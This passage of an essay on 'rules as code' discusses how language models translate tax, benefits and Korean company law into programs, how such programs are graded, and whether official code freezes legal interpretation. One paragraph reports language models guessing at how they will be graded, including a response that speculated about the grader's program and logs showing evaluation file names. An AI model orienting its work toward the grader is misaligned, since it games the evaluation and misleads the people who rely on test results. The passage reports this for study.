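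Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost a company that offered such a service and paid for its errors. If the system overstated the tax, the company would refund the difference. If it understated the tax by a large amount, the company would pay a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. If it gave no answer, the company would pay 270 dollars, the average cost of filing an American tax return. With rules written by people, GPT-5 cost 15.78 dollars per case. GPT-4.1 got one more case right but cost 247.99 dollars per case, because a few large errors can outweigh many correct answers. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on just 100 cases.

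The cases were also easier than real ones because they rely on nine sections of the tax code that researchers had edited to remove ambiguity, so a question like whether a loan is income should not arise. Even so, o3 wrote 15 programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Each program would have a trace in which every step followed from the one before. When an answer was accepted only if two separate attempts by o3 agreed, nine wrong answers were still accepted.

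### Checking an agency's explanation

Language models can also help check decisions that an agency has already made. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tried this with CalFresh, California's food benefits program, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They used a language model to translate the regulations and the agency's explanations into logic. They then checked for contradictions between the two with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together.

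In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was above the limit for a single person. His monthly income was 2,678.41 dollars (728.11 in wages and 1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the limit used in the check was 2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation on the income limit as its source.

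The researchers took 50 cases from published appeal decisions and made a reversed copy of each. The system judged about 98 percent of explanations correctly. It had more trouble naming the relevant regulations, especially in cases about income.

However, a county is unlikely to tell someone that he qualifies because he earns too much, and that mistake is easy to find. It is more likely to get the income wrong, and this case shows why that is harder to detect. At his hearing, the man testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count. Without them, his income would have been far below even the stricter limit of 1,354 dollars that applied to some applicants. The hearing decision cited a regulation under which the benefits do count, so the county was right. In the researchers' example, the solver received the total income as a fact, so it would have found the explanation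 consistent even if the county had been wrong to count the benefits.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their system tests whether an explanation can justify a decision, not whether the decision is correct. An agency could still run such a check before sending a letter, to catch explanations that cite the wrong rule. Ana's letter would pass, because an income of 1,300 justifies a refusal under rule 4.

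### A faithful copy of a disputed reading

Suppose the municipality asks a language model to turn its grant statute into rules. To test the rules, its lawyer writes down the correct decisions for 100 invented applicants, assuming that loans are income. For eight of them, this assumption decides whether they get the grant. Rules that count loans as income score 100, and otherwise identical rules that leave them out score 92, even if a court would later decide that loans are not income.

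Bae tried to avoid this problem by grading programs against an outside record. Listed companies in South Korea state in their annual reports whether they count as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae collected 10,901 such statements for 2015 to 2023 and compared them with the results of a program Bae wrote from the law. The program's results matched the companies' statements in 89.1 percent of cases.

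Coding the main text of the law accurately was not enough to reach this figure. When the criteria changed in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program that left out both this provision and a related rule allowing only one grace period agreed with the companies about five percentage points less often in the first three years.

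The transitional provision also contains an ambiguous sentence. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period, but the sentence excludes this for companies covered by the transition. It may mean that they cannot use the grace period until the transition ends, or that they can never use it. A company that had been too large since 2015 would keep its status until March 2021 under the first reading, but lose it in April 2018 under the second.

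Bae's program follows the strict reading. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements. Of these, 130 fit the strict reading and 59 fit the generous one. This is some evidence of how companies understood the law, but the companies could have misunderstood it, and many in the smaller group seem to have copied a sentence from an earlier report. Bae found no court ruling or official interpretation that settles the question.

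Four language models then wrote programs for the same task. With the provisions that Bae's search method had selected, programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's program in 98.9 percent of cases, but with the companies in only 89 percent. The first figure alone could overstate the model's success. The second doesn't measure its legal mistakes either, because the companies assessed themselves and Bae's program leaves out rules on ownership. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third seemed to involve those rules.

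The choice of standard also affected how large the difference between methods looked. Gemini did 2.1 percentage points better with Bae's search method than with a fixed list of provisions when judged against Bae's own program, but only 0.6 points better when judged against the companies' statements. Some of this discrepancy is unavoidable, because a more faithful copy of a program also copies its mistakes. In Bae's preplanned comparison, no way of selecting provisions was better for all four models.

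A program can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One model, which received only the current law without the transitional provision, wrote a program that gave the affected companies an ordinary three-year grace period from 2015. This produced the right status for the first three years, so test cases from 2016 would not have revealed the mistake. After that, the ordinary grace period and the transitional provision lead to different results on the strict reading. A lawyer who read the program could have noticed immediately that it relied on the wrong provision.

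Language models may try to guess how their answers will be graded. In a related test on German hospital rules, one response included notes about what the grader's own program might look like. Bae had also discarded an earlier round of tests because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. An agency that tests a model should therefore keep the expected answers where the model cannot access them.

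Formal checks are good at finding conflicting exceptions, programs that give no answer, and explanations that contradict a decision. They can find a misreading only by comparing it with a different reading. Several people or models can code the same provision separately, and a solver can then search for a case where the programs give different results. Bae mentions a 2026 study that did this with provisions of EU law. If one program for Ana's grant counted loans and another did not, the solver could produce an applicant like her, and a lawyer would have to decide which reading was right. If every program counted loans, the solver would find no such case.

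Some provisions are unsuitable for code, no matter how carefully people check it. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to keep offering them, but a judgment about whether there are "justified substantial doubts" can decide the matter instead of the count. Over four years, the share of sites below the minimum that were still entitled to continue rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program that only compared numbers would have rejected all of those sites.

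### Whether official code freezes the law

Critics of rules as code object that it fixes one reading of a law before anyone can dispute it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt made this argument in *Code-driven Law* (2020). When a rule is written in natural language, people can argue about what it means in a new situation, and courts can settle the argument once they know the facts. To write the rule as code, drafters and programmers have to choose an interpretation before the first case arises. If agencies and companies then treat that interpretation as the law, the drafters and programmers have taken over part of the courts' work.

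Schartum (2016) explains in *Law and algorithms in the public domain* that the designers of an automatic system are likely to answer questions of interpretation poorly because they must settle them before seeing any real cases. By contrast, Schartum notes, the circular letters that guide officials usually respond to problems that have already come up.

Software can also limit what a court can see. American disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), a data scientist describes an update that stopped examiners from using a particular rule to decide a claim, although the agency had not changed the regulation. A judge who later reviews the file sees no trace of the removed option and so has no reason to ask about it.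 The update may well have been correct, since the agency wanted to prevent accidental use of the rule, but a wrong update would be just as hard for the judge to notice.

Supporters of rules as code can reply that a program fixes one interpretation of the law whether or not anyone publishes it. Ana's municipality decided that loans are income when it installed rule 2. If it had published the rule, as the Dutch court required the ministers responsible for AERIUS to do, people could have objected before anyone lost a grant. Schartum's criticism supports this reply because it concerns interpretations that agencies make in private, which he calls "hidden" quasi-legislation.

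This reply is convincing for programs that an agency would automate anyway, but weaker if official code encourages agencies to automate decisions that officials would otherwise have made individually. Publishing the code also does not give critics the power to change it. HMRC published the logic of its employment status tool, but the underlying legal dispute took years to reach the Supreme Court.

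Schartum considers several ways to give people more influence. In one, an agency publishes its interpretation and courts can reject it. Ana could then argue that another reading of "income" is better, and the judge would not have to follow the program. Schartum fears that complaints about even a small percentage of decisions would overwhelm an agency that handles huge numbers of cases. That is a real problem, but one successful complaint about rule 2 could prevent thousands of others if the agency corrected the rule for everyone.

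The agency could instead put its interpretation into a binding regulation after a public consultation. People could object to a definition or to the use of an unreliable register before the program starts, and a ministry would make the final decision. But the interpretation would be harder to challenge afterwards, because a court would have to find fault with the regulation itself. The objection that code freezes the law is therefore much stronger against binding code than against the Australian kind, which accompanies the statute but is not binding.

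Parliament could also answer these questions when it passes the law, as the New Zealand team had in mind. It would have the clearest authority to choose, but would still have to think of loans.

An agency that publishes its code should also describe the rules in ordinary language. Schartum points out that such a description is less precise than the code, but far more people can read it.

Official code also does not have to settle every question. The lawyer who reviewed Bae's work preferred the strict reading of the Korean provision but recommended presenting both. A published program could show both readings and report that the law is unclear in the 189 cases where they differ. These are less than 2 percent of the total, so nearly all companies would still get a definite answer, and the others would know which question to take to the ministry or a court.
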